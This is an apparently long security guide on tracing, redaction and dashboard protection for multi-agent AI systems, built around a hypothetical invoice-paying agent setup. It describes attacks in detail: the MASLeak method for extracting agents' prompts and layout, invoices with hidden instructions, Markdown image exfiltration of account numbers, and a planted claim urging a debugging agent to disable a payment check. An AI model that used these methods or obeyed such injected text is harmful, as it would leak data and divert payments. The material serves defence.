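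Muruaga proposes a threshold that sends fewer than 15% of actions to a person for approval and lets fewer than 1% run without approval when they needed it. For a system that makes 400 tool calls a day, 15% would mean up to 60 requests, probably too many for one clerk to read carefully. The AgentDojo test simulated its approvals, so it doesn't measure how fatigue would affect a human reviewer.

According to Cybernews, Cherny addresses the problem by recommending that developers use Claude Code's "auto mode" instead of maintaining "finicky allow/deny lists". Auto mode reduces the number of prompts, but it does not by itself keep secrets out of saved commands. Cherny agreed when a reader pointed out that it could expose secrets in the same way.

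The expense company can handle most requests without the clerk. Payments that match an approved invoice and the supplier register can go through automatically, and the gateway can refuse actions nobody needs, such as deleting the mailbox. The clerk then reviews only new suppliers, changed account numbers and unusually large sums. The approval page should take the payee and amount from the bank's order and the register, since a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary. If nobody answers the approval request, the payment should wait.

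The person who wants the work done may also be the wrong person to approve it. The employee in NordLayer's Confluence case would presumably have approved the new API token without hesitation. When a supplier's account number changes, the company can require approval from a second employee who did not start the task and who calls the supplier first.

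## Recording traces without storing secrets

A credential proxy keeps the bank key out of the payment agent's context, but the proxy's logging code can copy the key into a trace. Traces also combine data that the other controls keep separate, such as suppliers' emails, the agents' instructions and payment details. The company needs much of this data to find errors, so it has to decide what to record, what to mask and when to delete the traces.

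### One trace of the invoice task

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the operation names `chat` for a model call, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent. The table shows Monday's €1,840 payment in the first version of the expense system, where all content recording is switched on and the logging code copies whole web requests.

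| Span | Content | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_agent` orchestrator | The clerk's request and user number | Who can order payments, and when they do it |
| 2. `chat` (orchestrator) | System prompt, tool definitions, the model's reasoning and answer | The payment rules, and every tool with its parameters |
| 3. `invoke_agent` mail agent | The orchestrator's message | Which agent passes work to which |
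| 4. `execute_tool` find invoices | Search terms, the whole email and attachment, request headers | The supplier's contacts and bank details, and the mailbox token |
| 5. `chat` (mail agent) | System prompt, the email again, the extracted details | How the agent recognizes an invoice |
| 6. `invoke_agent` payment agent | The payment order | What a normal order looks like |
| 7. `execute_tool` create transfer | Amount, account number, the bank's answer, request headers | The payment token, and the account balance if the bank returns it |

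The email appears in more than one span because the program sends the model its whole context in every round. If the mail agent calls its model three times after opening the email, the trace contains four full copies, one in the tool's result and three in the model's inputs. Parts of the email also appear in the mail agent's report and in the orchestrator's later inputs. Masking only the tool's result would leave the other three copies and these parts unmasked.

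The conventions for model and tool calls have no field for authorization headers. Headers get into a trace when logging code copies a whole request or saves an error message that quotes one. Sim, which makes open-source software for agent workflows, warns that outside services often repeat parts of a request in their errors. A failed transfer could therefore expose more than a successful one.

Messages between agents can contain personal data that never reaches the final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 1,000 scenarios. In multi-agent systems, messages between agents contained private data that the task did not require in 68.8% of runs, while final outputs did so in 27.2%. One scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation but had sent a patient's complete medical record to another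 agent.

The models are no longer current, and the benchmark counts unnecessary sharing as a leak even if no outsider sees it. That strict definition is still relevant here because tracing stores messages that would otherwise not be kept. The study also cites Green and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models often include private data in their reasoning even when the final answer looks safe.

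### Why engineers and attackers want the same fields

Suppose the €1,840 went to the wrong account. The times and status codes would show only that the bank accepted a transfer at 10:03 and that no step failed. To find the cause, an engineer has to compare the account number in the email, the mail agent's report and the payment order. If the number was wrong in the email, the cause is probably fraud. If it changed in the report, the model may have misread the invoice or followed instructions in hidden text. The system prompt and tool definitions then help the engineer decide what to fix.

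An attacker can use the same fields to plan an attack. If a system prompt exempts payments under €2,000 from approval, a fraudster who reads it can send an invoice for €1,950. Knowing the layout also helps an attacker choose which agent to target, as the Agent-in-the-Middle tests showed.

### Extracting prompts and layout without the traces

An agent system's prompts and layout can leak even when its traces are kept private. *MASLeak* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) extracted both from systems where the attacker could only send text to the first agent and read the last agent's output. The attacker initially knew only what the system was for.

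Each query does three jobs. It asks the agent for its name, instructions or tools. It provides a template containing an invented agent's entry, followed by a blank entry for the real agent to fill in. It also tells the agent to repeat the whole query in its output, so the next agent receives the query along with the entries collected so far. For agent *i*, the probability of success is

P(the query reaches *i*) × P(*i* reveals its data) × P(the data survive to the final output)

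where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Earlier methods for extracting prompts from single agents addressed only the second factor. The attack software sends several differently worded queries and keeps the details that recur, which filters out tools or instructions that a model has made up. It needed 8.7 queries on average.

The team generated 810 test systems, each with three to six agents, for software, finance and medicine. The table shows the average results for each model.

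| Information | Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Similarity of meaning | 85.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 72.3% |
| System prompts | Contains the exact text | 72.4% | 57.3% | 59.7% | 52.3% |
| Task instructions | Similarity of meaning | 89.0% | 76.0% | 72.7% | 84.6% |
| Tools | Correctly identified | 56.7% | 35.2% | 71.1% | 44.2% |
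| Number of agents | F1 score | 98.6% | 94.4% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Layout | Structural similarity | 90.4% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 88.7% |

The paper's headline figures for the attack are 87% for prompts and task instructions and 92% for architecture. The 87% matches the similarity scores for GPT-4o, while the other three models averaged between 74% and 78%. Copies of the systems built from the stolen details still gave answers about 93% similar in meaning to the originals'. As a baseline, the researchers asked a model to guess each system's design from a description of its task, and the guesses scored 18.2% overall, compared with 74.3% for the attack.

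The attack also worked on applications that the team had not generated automatically. It averaged 79.2% on ten published examples from CrewAI and 81.4% on ten applications that recruited experts had built on the Coze platform. Scores varied widely between applications, and the attack scored only 22.7% on a CrewAI screenplay writer.

Adding defensive instructions or markers to every agent's prompt reduced the overall score from 74.3% to between 45.4% and 49.8% and made responses take 2.1 times as long on average. Summarizing long messages between agents reduced the similarity of the stolen task instructions from 82.1% to 49.2%, but reduced the similarity of the stolen system prompts only from 75.5% to 66.2%.

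MASLeak may be less of a threat to the expense system. The study excluded systems in which an orchestrator chooses the next step at run time, and its main tests used models from 2024. The attacker must also see the final output, and a supplier who emails the accounts mailbox normally can't see it. However, in *CIA*, Wu, Lin and colleagues also inferred the communication layout of multi-agent systems from outside.

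The company should therefore assume that an attacker may learn its prompts and layout, which is another reason to keep credentials out of prompts and enforce payment limits in the gateway. Traces still need protection because they contain the exact text of every prompt. They also contain emails, account numbers and tokens, which MASLeak does not target.

### Seven choices about a trace

The company can act on trace data at several points, from the agent's software to final deletion. The options below follow that order, and the company can combine them.

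| Choice | What remains exposed |
|---|---|
| Record metadata only | Agent names, tools, times and layout |
| Record content on request | Everything in the runs selected |
| Redact before sending | Whatever the redaction rules miss |
| Redact on arrival | Whatever the rules miss, and the original until it reaches the redactor |
| Encrypt | Everything the viewer decrypts for its users |
| Restrict access | Misuse by authorized people, or theft of their accounts |
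| Delete | Everything until the deadline, and copies stored elsewhere |

Metadata is enough to diagnose many everyday problems. Model names, token counts, durations and error types can show that an agent is slow, expensive or stuck in a loop, but not why an account number changed.

**Recording content on request** could mean switching it on for one agent for an afternoon, or leaving it on only in a test system with invented invoices. If a fraud happens while recording is off, the traces won't include its content. The company could instead redact all content, keep it in a separate store for a short time, and retain it longer only for cases under investigation.

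### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Under OpenTelemetry's current conventions, monitoring libraries should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, but should let users turn capture on. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that this data can be sensitive, large, expensive to store and subject to regulation.

| Field | Default | Example from the invoice trace |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.request.model` and token counts | Recorded if available | The model the mail agent uses |
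| `gen_ai.tool.name` and `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recorded if available | "Find invoices", and what the tool does |
| `server.address` | Recorded | The address of the model service |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Off | The payment agent's system prompt |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages` | Off | The supplier's email and the agent's report |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Off | The account number and the bank's answer |
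| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Off | The parameters of every tool |

Even a metadata-only trace can reveal the system's layout. The nesting of the spans shows which agent called which, and the tool descriptions show what each agent can do. An attacker who reads such a trace could get most of the structural information that MASLeak extracts, without sending a query.

Under the conventions, users who need content can put it directly on the spans, which suits test systems or storage that meets the applicable privacy rules. Alternatively, they can keep it in external storage and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or large amounts of data, because the company can then control access to the content separately.

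External storage needs its own settings because the function that uploads content is meant to work independently of the switches for recording content on spans. Libraries should also call it whether or not they keep the span, so a company that keeps one trace in ten to save space could still upload the content of all ten. The function can also modify content before anything else records it, which makes it useful for redaction.

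A product may still record content despite the recommended default. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed libraries to capture prompts and answers as long as users could switch this off. Under the current text, libraries based on version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old format until users choose the new one. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, shows that OpenTelemetry's library for OpenAI's Python software captures content only if users enable it. By contrast, tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak*, a practitioner's blog post, describes hosted tracing tools that capture whole requests and responses by default. The company should inspect a real trace after each software update.

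The conventions could also change. OpenTelemetry lists their status as "Development", and a notice on its website, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository for them. If a later version renames a field, a redaction rule that uses the old name will stop working.

### Redacting before sending or on arrival

Redacting traces before sending them to an outside tracing service keeps the original text inside the company's network. A post on tianpan.co describes a security team that found its company's prompts and responses going to an outside logging service without a data-processing agreement. They contained medical summaries, payment keys that support staff had pasted by accident and a confidential acquisition memo, and the service kept them for 400 days. According to the post, which does not name the company, no attacker was involved. An engineer had installed the service's library during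 a hackathon, and the library's settings determined what data left the company.

The post proposes a separate decision for every field. In the invoice trace, the company could record model names and durations unchanged and replace the clerk's user number with a salted hash, so engineers can connect one person's runs without seeing who that person is. It could keep prompt text with names and credentials masked. The bank's answers and authorization headers would never leave the network. Software should mask any field that has no rule, since a library update may add new fields.

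With redaction on arrival, the tracing service redacts data before storing it. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes a service that does this by default and replaces each recognized credential with `[SECRET]`, so an engineer can see that a credential was there but not its value. A single set of rules covers every agent, including one whose developers forgot to add redaction. However, the unredacted data has already crossed the network and reached the service's software. The expense company should therefore redact on its own side first and use redaction on arrival to catch some of what its rules missed.

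### How software recognizes a secret

**Pattern matching** is fast and makes few errors on known key formats, but it can't recognize formats it has no rule for. The scanners that missed some of the secrets in Claude Code's settings files used this method.

**An entropy test** measures how varied the characters in a string are:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the string made up of character *i*. A string of identical characters scores 0, and a long random string scores high. The weak password "Summer2026" scores about 2.9 bits per character. A Git commit identifier, which is not secret, has 40 hexadecimal characters and typically scores about 3.7. A threshold of 3.5 would therefore miss the password and mask the identifier.

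For this reason, LangWatch combines the test with other evidence. It masks an unknown string if it has a vendor-style prefix followed by a random-looking body. It also masks a value if the surrounding text labels it as a password and the value looks like a credential. LangWatch tries to leave commit identifiers readable, and treats masking too much as a bug as serious as a leak.

**Tracking a secret from its source** involves less guessing, because the program that fetches a credential has its exact value. Sim keeps a list of the secrets each run has used. Before text reaches a model, trace or error report, Sim replaces any of those values with the name of its variable. In the expense system, `{{BANK_KEY}}` would appear instead of the key, so an engineer would know which key to replace if something went wrong. When a run's list is incomplete, Sim withholds the payload from the trace but keeps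 details such as the status and timing.

Exact matching misses any changed form of a secret. For example, one common login method encodes the username and password as a new string before putting them in the authorization header, so the original password doesn't appear there. A program could also print a key one character at a time. Sim does not replace secrets shorter than eight characters, because doing so would also mask ordinary words and numbers. Exact matching also can't find a password that a supplier included in an email, since the company's software never fetched it. The company needs pattern rules for those cases.

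Personal data is harder to find than credentials. A pattern can match a normal email address but not one written out as "first dot last at gmail", according to tianpan.co. Software trained to recognize names and places can help, but it also makes mistakes. It is safer to leave the email's text out of long-lived traces altogether.

### How many secrets remain

A high detection rate can still leave many secrets in storage. Suppose a system records 200,000 spans a day, one in 1,000 contains a secret, the redactor catches 95% of those, and the company keeps traces for 90 days. The system then records 200 secrets a day and misses 10. After 90 days, the store contains

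200,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 90 = 900 secrets

and stays at that level, because each day's deletions balance the new leaks.

| Change | Secrets in store |
|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| Redactor catches 99% | 180 |
| Company keeps traces for 14 days | 140 |
| One span in 10,000 contains a secret | 90 |
| All three | About 3 |

These invented figures show why better detection should not be the only goal. In this example, stopping the logging code from copying headers might help more than improving the redactor from 95% to 99%. If the redactor also masks one clean span in 1,000, it makes about 200 wrong replacements a day, slightly more than its 190 correct ones.

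The 900 missed secrets could be many copies of one key, since a redactor that doesn't recognize a key's format will usually miss it every time it appears. The damage they could do depends mainly on how long they stay valid. If they were all ten-minute tokens, an average of only 0.07 would be valid at any moment, but if they were API keys that nobody replaces, all 900 might still work.

### Two ways around redaction

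The calculation assumes that every secret passes through the redactor. Two flaws that became public in 2026 show how data can bypass it.

LangSmith is a LangChain service for storing and viewing traces. Its software libraries have a setting that hides a model's outputs. *CVE-2026-41182* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software vulnerabilities, explains that the setting did not cover streaming, in which a model returns its answer piece by piece. The library saved each piece as a separate `new_token` event, but the redaction code processed only the run's input and output fields, so the complete answer remained readable in the list of events.

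In the expense system, a developer could have seen a masked output field and concluded that the supplier's account number was hidden. Version 0.5.19 of the JavaScript library and version 0.7.31 of the Python library fix the flaw, which is rated medium severity (5.3 out of 10). Updating a library does not remove text it has already sent. Checking each event separately would not be enough, because a key split over five events might not match a pattern in any of them. The software has to join the pieces before checking them or leave the events out of the trace. The April 2026 copy of OpenTelemetry's conventions has only a placeholder under the heading for streamed content.

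The second flaw exposed credentials in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to model providers. Companies can add their own checks, called guardrails, to the gateway. According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), the gateway kept each request's headers in memory for internal use. If a custom guardrail returned the entire request as its result, LiteLLM logged that result without removing the headers. Plain-text API keys could then appear in the administrators' spending logs and in OpenTelemetry traces.

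The leak could affect only LiteLLM users with a guardrail that returned this data. LiteLLM rated the incident as high severity and said its duration was unknown. It advised users to install version 1.82.3 or later, check stored logs and traces, and replace any credentials that might have appeared in them.

In both cases, the software removed sensitive data from the places its developers had considered but recorded the same data elsewhere. The expense company can reduce this risk by recording only fields it has explicitly approved. For a guardrail, it needs to record only the decision and a short reason code, not the request. The company should also check the complete record, including events, error messages and nested fields, just before sending it.

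### Encryption, access and retention

Encryption protects traces if someone steals a disk or a backup without the key. It does not stop an attacker who uses an engineer's account, because the trace viewer decrypts the data for anyone allowed to see it. Attacking the viewer itself can also expose the decrypted traces. The company can limit the damage by encrypting different agents' content with different keys and giving the viewer only the keys it needs.

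Access rules can follow the same division. Most engineers need only the metadata, and a few may need the redacted content for the agents they maintain. Anyone who needs an original email can open it in the mailbox, where the usual permissions apply. LiteLLM's advice to restrict access to both the spending logs and the tracing system also applies, since a copy of the key in either place exposes it.

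Long retention periods for traces can undo other privacy arrangements. A post on tianpan.co reports that LangSmith's hosted service keeps ordinary traces for 14 days but traces with feedback for 400, so clicking "thumbs down" on a bad answer can keep the user's data for more than a year. The post also notes that some model providers offer contracts under which they do not store prompts, but a company would gain little from such a contract if its tracing service kept the same prompts for 400 days. These figures come from a blog and may change, so they are worth checking against the company's current contract.

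Deletion also has to cover backups, exported files and content in external storage. If the company deletes only the span, it loses the reference to a stored email, but the email remains. Setting an expiry date on the content when saving it is safer.

### Deleting content but keeping evidence

Investigators may need records long after the company should have deleted the personal data in them. For example, a supplier might dispute Monday's payment nine months later. Keeping every trace in full until then would mean storing thousands of unrelated emails to settle a few disputes, but if the company deletes everything after two weeks, it may be unable to show which agent sent the payment or who approved it.

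The company can keep a smaller audit record for longer than the trace. For the payment, the record would include the task, agent, invoice number, rule applied, approver, time and result, but not the prompt or email. It can also list the credentials the run used, by name only. Sim keeps such a list and also records the identity under which each run used the secrets. If the bank key later turns out to have leaked, investigators can find every run that used it.

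A hash chain can show whether anyone has changed these records. The logging software first computes a short value from the content with HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons use. It then combines that value with the metadata and the previous link:

- *cₙ* = HMAC(*kₙ*, content of record *n*)
- *hₙ* = hash(*hₙ*₋₁, metadata of record *n*, *cₙ*)

The software generates a new random key *kₙ* for each record and stores it with the content. After two weeks the company deletes the key and the content but keeps *cₙ*, *hₙ* and the metadata. Anyone can still recompute the chain, because it includes *cₙ* and not the content. Changing a time or an approver's name would change *hₙ* and every later link.

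The random key matters because invoices contain guessable values. An amount from one cent to €10,000 has only one million possible values, so if the software used an ordinary hash, an attacker could hash every one within seconds and see which matched. Without *kₙ*, the attacker cannot test guesses against *cₙ*.

If the company deletes *kₙ*, however, it can no longer check whether a copy of the email that the supplier produces during the dispute matches what the agent read. It could keep *kₙ* in a separate, restricted store until the period for disputes has passed, but anyone who obtained the key could then test guesses about the deleted content. For most routine traces, deleting the key with the content is the better choice.

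Someone who controls the audit store could rewrite a record and recompute all later links. To make this detectable, the company should regularly send the latest *hₙ* to a system with different administrators. The chain cannot prove that the logging software recorded the truth, and it cannot restore deleted text. If each agent also signs its records, investigators can tell which agent's key was used.

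The expense company might keep redacted trace content for 14 days, metadata for 90 days and audit records for as long as disputes are possible. Invoices belong in its accounting system, which has its own retention rules. When the company suspects fraud, it should copy the affected traces to a restricted case folder before their deletion date. A named person should approve the copy and set a new deletion date for it, so that one investigation does not extend the retention of every trace.

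## Securing dashboards, trace viewers and debugging tools

Engineers at the expense company read traces on a web page that collects records from all three agents, so an attacker who breaks into the page can read more than an attacker who hijacks a single agent. Hosted services such as LangSmith collect far more, nearly a billion events a day according to Miggo Security.

Some of these tools also let staff instruct agents or start programs, so an intruder can do more than read.

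| Tool | Normal use | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trace viewer | Reading past runs | Emails, prompts, account numbers and any secrets that redaction missed |
| Agent dashboard | Giving agents tasks and watching them work | The use of the agents' tools and credentials |
| Debugging tool | Starting and testing MCP servers | Control of the engineer's computer |

### An agent dashboard without a working login

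On 31 August, the evaluation organization METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held an API key for METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had deliberately put the agents' dashboard on the internet behind a Google login. The app was vibe-coded, meaning an AI model had written the code on request, and it contained a flaw that silently disabled the login. For several days, anyone who found the dashboard could use it.

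The attack probably went as follows:

1. The attacker searched public lists of newly issued website certificates for names that suggested language models or agents. METR suspects this but has not confirmed it.
2. The attacker opened the dashboard and got an agent to reveal the API key for its model provider.
3. The attacker added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the server directly, to keep access to it.
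4. For three weeks, the attacker ran public models with the stolen API key.

This usage was worth about $600,000, or roughly $28,600 a day on average, although the models' developer had given METR the credits for free. METR gives three reasons why it did not notice sooner. Its large evaluations often produce strange errors, including rate-limit errors that do not reflect high usage, so staff had learned to expect them. Its usage dashboard did not show all users the requests that had run into rate limits. And because METR was not paying, its budget did not limit usage, and it had no way to put a spending limit on this type of key.

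METR eventually realized that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation. It revoked the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk for investigation. It also replaced every credential on the server and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR found no compromise beyond the one API key. Calif, METR's security consultant, validated these findings and made its own assessment.

The attacker never had to get past METR's main defences because the personal server was outside them. In a February post, METR (2026) had described these defences, which included phishing-resistant logins, a list of approved devices and an internal proxy that checks a token on every model request. METR also ranks its data and credentials in four levels of sensitivity, and the stolen key belonged to the second-lowest. Such a ranking can understate the risk of a key that reveals nothing confidential but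 can be used to run up a large bill.

METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials or data on outside machines, and now formally reviews any application a researcher wants to make public. It has also reduced false alarms and added spending alerts where providers allow them. Alerts work better if each project has its own key. A daily total of $28,600 may look normal for a whole evaluation organization, but it would stand out on a key that one researcher normally uses for $200 of tests.

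With a credential proxy, the agent would have had no key to reveal. The attacker could still have assigned tasks to the agents through the open dashboard, but only until someone closed it.

### A public viewer connected to unpublished data

METR learned of the second incident, in early May, from a tip. The attackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used agents heavily to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They also tried passwords leaked from other sites, requested OAuth tokens, scanned newly deployed services and sent phishing messages to staff.

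During the same period, METR's public transcript viewer accidentally let visitors run read-only SQL queries on its database. By default, these queries covered only public data, but a bug allowed visitors to reach unpublished evaluation data too. That data was supposed to come only from non-sensitive models, but the database mistakenly included some outputs from METR's sensitive category, which covers private models and models' hidden reasoning.

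After the tip, METR switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data. This took the vulnerable query service offline, but METR restored it a few days later without having noticed the bug. An independent security researcher then found and reported the bug, and METR shut the service down and paid a reward.

The attackers had probed the query service before METR knew about them, and did not return after METR restored it. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any non-public data. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to exploit the bug, work out which transcripts were sensitive and download them without triggering an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. This conclusion is plausible, but depends on how complete METR's logs were at the time. METR has since extended its logging of database queries and API usage.

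METR now runs its public applications in a separate environment, so that a wrong setting there cannot expose internal data. It has also hired a security lead, shut down systems it no longer needed, made its credentials expire sooner and reduced various permissions. METR says its account of these measures was accurate as of 30 July.

### Links and shared prompts that redirect data

METR's incidents began with mistakes in its own systems. A flaw in a tracing service can also expose the companies that buy it, as two cases involving LangSmith show.

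LangSmith Studio is a web interface for working on agents. Developers can use it with servers of their own, so a Studio link can contain a setting called `baseUrl` that names the server to contact. Miggo found that Studio did not check this address before sending the user's credentials there. An attacker could exploit the flaw, CVE-2026-25750, in four steps:

1. An engineer who is logged in to LangSmith visits a hostile page, or an ordinary page that shows a hostile advertisement.
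2. A script on the page makes the browser open Studio with the attacker's server as the `baseUrl`.
3. Studio sends the attacker's server the engineer's bearer token, user ID and workspace ID.
4. The attacker presents the token to the real LangSmith and gets the engineer's access.

The CVE Program's *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026) describes an attack that is slightly harder than Miggo's because the victim has to click a link. In neither attack does the engineer type a password into a fake page, so training staff to spot fake login pages would not help much.

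The attacker could read database results, customer records and system prompts, and could change settings or delete projects. Miggo notes that traces often keep raw details of tool calls even when a company masks some inputs and outputs. The stolen token expired after five minutes, but a script fetching ten traces a second could copy 3,000 before then, and the attacker could repeat the attack if the engineer opened another hostile page. The attacker could not have used the stolen token if it had been sender-constrained.

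LangChain fixed the flaw by making Studio contact only servers that the user has approved in advance. Companies that run LangSmith themselves have to install the fix. The CVE Program lists the fix under version 0.12.71 of the Helm chart, the package used to install LangSmith, while Miggo lists it under LangSmith version 0.12.71 and Helm chart version 0.12.33. Administrators should therefore check both the LangSmith version and the chart version.

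In the second case, AgentSmith, a shared agent contained the attacker's server address. Users can publish prompts and agents in LangSmith's public library. Noma Security found that an attacker could publish an agent there that sent all its model requests through the attacker's server (The Hacker News, 2025). When a user clicked "Try It" and entered a prompt, the server received the prompt, any attached files and possibly the user's OpenAI API key. If the user copied the agent into a company account, the leak would continue with every later use. According to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*, the attacker could also change the model's answers before they reached the user.

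LangChain stated that the flaw affected only public sharing, not private agents or the core platform. After the fix, users who copy an agent with its own proxy settings see a warning. An engineer at the expense company might test a public "invoice reader" with a real invoice before copying it. A warning that appears only during copying would come too late to protect that invoice, so the company should require made-up data for such tests.

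A similar problem appeared in LangSmith's software library in 2026. A program that loads a public prompt may also load settings that send its model traffic to an attacker's server. According to OSV, prompts from a company's own account are also risky, because someone with a leaked LangSmith key can replace them. The company should review prompt changes as carefully as code changes, since a prompt can control where data goes.

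A web request can redirect traces to an attacker's server. When one program calls another, tracing software often passes identifiers in a header so that both programs' spans appear in the same trace. GitLab's *LangSmith Client SDK Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery via Tracing Header Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in which an attacker could add a server address to such a header and the library would send trace data there. Companies that cannot update the library immediately can remove or check the header on requests from outside, as OSV (2026) advises.

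In all four cases, an outsider could choose where sensitive data was sent. The expense company should set the addresses of its tracing and model services in its own configuration and ignore any address that arrives in a link, prompt or request. It can also block outgoing connections to other addresses, which would protect against similar, undiscovered flaws.

### A debugging tool that ran commands for any website

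MCP Inspector is Anthropic's official tool for testing MCP servers. It has a web page, where a developer chooses what to test, and a proxy that carries out those choices, sometimes by starting a program on the same computer. Tenable, a security company, found that the proxy required no login and would start any program named in a request. The proxy also accepted connections from any network the computer was on, and its settings allowed any website to send it requests.

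An attacker on the same office network could therefore send the proxy a command directly. An attacker elsewhere needed only to get the developer to visit a web page with a script that told the browser to contact the proxy. A firewall at the edge of the network would not block this request, because the browser runs on the developer's computer. In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, Lumelsky (2025) demonstrated this attack for Oligo Security using 0.0.0.0, an address that some browsers let websites use to reach programs on the visitor's machine. The attacker could then run commands with the developer's rights and read any credentials the developer could read. Lumelsky also found copies of the tool exposed to the internet.

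Version 0.14.1 of the Inspector fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-49596. The proxy now creates a random token when it starts and refuses requests without it. It also accepts connections only from the same computer, and only from the Inspector's own page. Developers can still turn off the token check, but the setting's name, `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH`, makes them unlikely to do so by accident.

The fix for the MCP Inspector flaw came 79 days after Tenable sent Anthropic the details. The two companies had already spent nearly three weeks agreeing on how Tenable should submit them, according to Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution*. Lumelsky's team independently reported the same flaw in April, so others could also have found it during the wait.

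| Flaw | Reported to the maintainer | Fixed | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSmith | 29 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | Noma Security and LangChain found none |
| MCP Inspector, CVE-2025-49596 | 26 March 2025 | 13 June 2025 | CISA listed none on 13 June 2025 |
| LangSmith Studio, CVE-2026-25750 | 1 December 2025 | Hosted service: 15 or 20 December 2025, as Miggo gives both dates. Self-hosted: 20 December | LangChain found none by 7 January 2026, and CISA listed none on 5 March |

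CISA assessed the Inspector flaw on the day it was fixed, so its assessment, reproduced in GCVE's *MCP Inspector proxy server lacks authentication between the Inspector client and proxy* (2025), does not cover later attacks. Maintainers would also have trouble detecting such attacks, because use of a stolen LangSmith token looks like the engineer's normal session, and an attack on MCP Inspector leaves its evidence on the developer's computer. The lack of known exploitation is therefore only weak evidence that nobody used these flaws. Among the incidents and flaws described here, METR's stolen key is the only confirmed theft.

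### How hostile text in a trace attacks its reader

An outsider can also attack the trace page without an open login or a stolen token. Anyone who can email the accounts mailbox can put text into the expense company's traces, which an engineer may open weeks later.

**Text that runs as code.** Web pages mix text with commands, including scripts. Suppose the fraudster's invoice contains a script and the trace page inserts the email into its own code unchanged. The engineer's browser then runs the script as part of the page. The script can open any trace the engineer is allowed to see and send it to the fraudster. If the page can also send instructions to agents, the script can send them in the engineer's name. Programmers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS.

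MCP Inspector had a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw three months after the fix for CVE-2025-49596. GitLab's *MCP Inspector is Vulnerable to Potential Command Execution via XSS* (2025) explains that a hostile MCP server could return a web address that ran as a script when the Inspector displayed it. The script could use the proxy to run commands on the developer's computer. The earlier fix did little to prevent this because the script ran inside the page that the proxy trusted. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw.

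Many viewers display Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, and its images can leak data. The browser requests an image from the address in the text as soon as the page opens, and that address can contain data. The fraudster might tell the mail agent to end its report with an image whose address is the fraudster's server name followed by the supplier's account number. If the agent complies, the fraudster receives the account number when an engineer opens the trace.

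This works even if the mail agent has no internet access, because the engineer's browser makes the request. It also needs no script, so a viewer that removes scripts but loads images is still vulnerable. Even if the model ignores the instruction, an image in the original email can reveal to the fraudster when someone opened the trace and from which network.

**Prompt injection through logs.** The company may use another agent to review failed runs and suggest repairs. Text in a trace can then carry a prompt injection to that agent, just as an email can to the mail agent. An attack that failed the first time may succeed now, because the debugging agent may run on a weaker model, have different tools, or have been built on the assumption that the company's own logs are safe.

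For example, an invoice might state that payments fail because the account check is out of date, and that engineers have agreed to turn it off. The payment agent cannot turn the check off, but a debugging agent with access to the company's code might propose the change or even make it.

The debugging agent should read only the trace under investigation and have no credentials that can change the system. It can propose a repair, and an engineer can compare the proposal with the original evidence before making any change. The viewer has to treat the agent's answer as untrusted too, since it can contain an image address copied from the trace.

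### Displaying content as inert text

The safest trace page shows content exactly as the agent received it, with no formatting, images or clickable links. The page's software converts every character that has a special meaning in HTML before displaying the text. An opening angle bracket, for example, becomes `&lt;`, which the browser shows as a bracket but does not treat as the start of a tag. The software should convert the text when displaying it, not when storing it, because investigators need the original and other programs may require a different conversion.

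This rule applies to everything in the trace, including agents' outputs, not just to emails. Tool names, error messages, file names and web addresses can all contain text from an outsider.

A second safeguard is a content security policy, a list of rules that the server sends with the page and the browser enforces. The company can use it to allow scripts and images only from its own server and to let the page send data only there. If a programmer then forgets to convert a field, the browser will normally refuse to run the script or load the fraudster's image. But the policy does not stop an engineer from clicking a link in the text, which would send the link's address, and any data in it, to the fraudster. The page should therefore show links as plain text.

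Engineers sometimes need to see an invoice as the clerk saw it. The viewer can render the document as an image on an isolated machine without internet access and display that. This takes more work than opening the attachment in the browser, but it also shows the engineer whether any text is invisible to a human reader.

Another program can execute trace text that the viewer displays safely. If an engineer exports traces to a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet program may treat a field that begins with an equals sign as a formula. The export function should mark such fields as text.

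### Refusing access when the login fails

METR does not explain what disabled its researcher's login, but this kind of error is easy to make. An app may read its login service's address from a setting and skip the login check if the setting is missing, because that is convenient on the programmer's own computer. If someone later installs the app on a public server without the setting, it will appear to work normally but let everyone in.

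The trace page should refuse to start if any part of the login configuration is missing. If the login service stops responding, the page should reject new visitors until the service returns, because otherwise an attacker could cause an outage to get in. Engineers then lose access to traces during an outage, perhaps when they need them to find its cause. The company can keep an emergency account for this, with its credential in a sealed store and an alert whenever anyone uses it.

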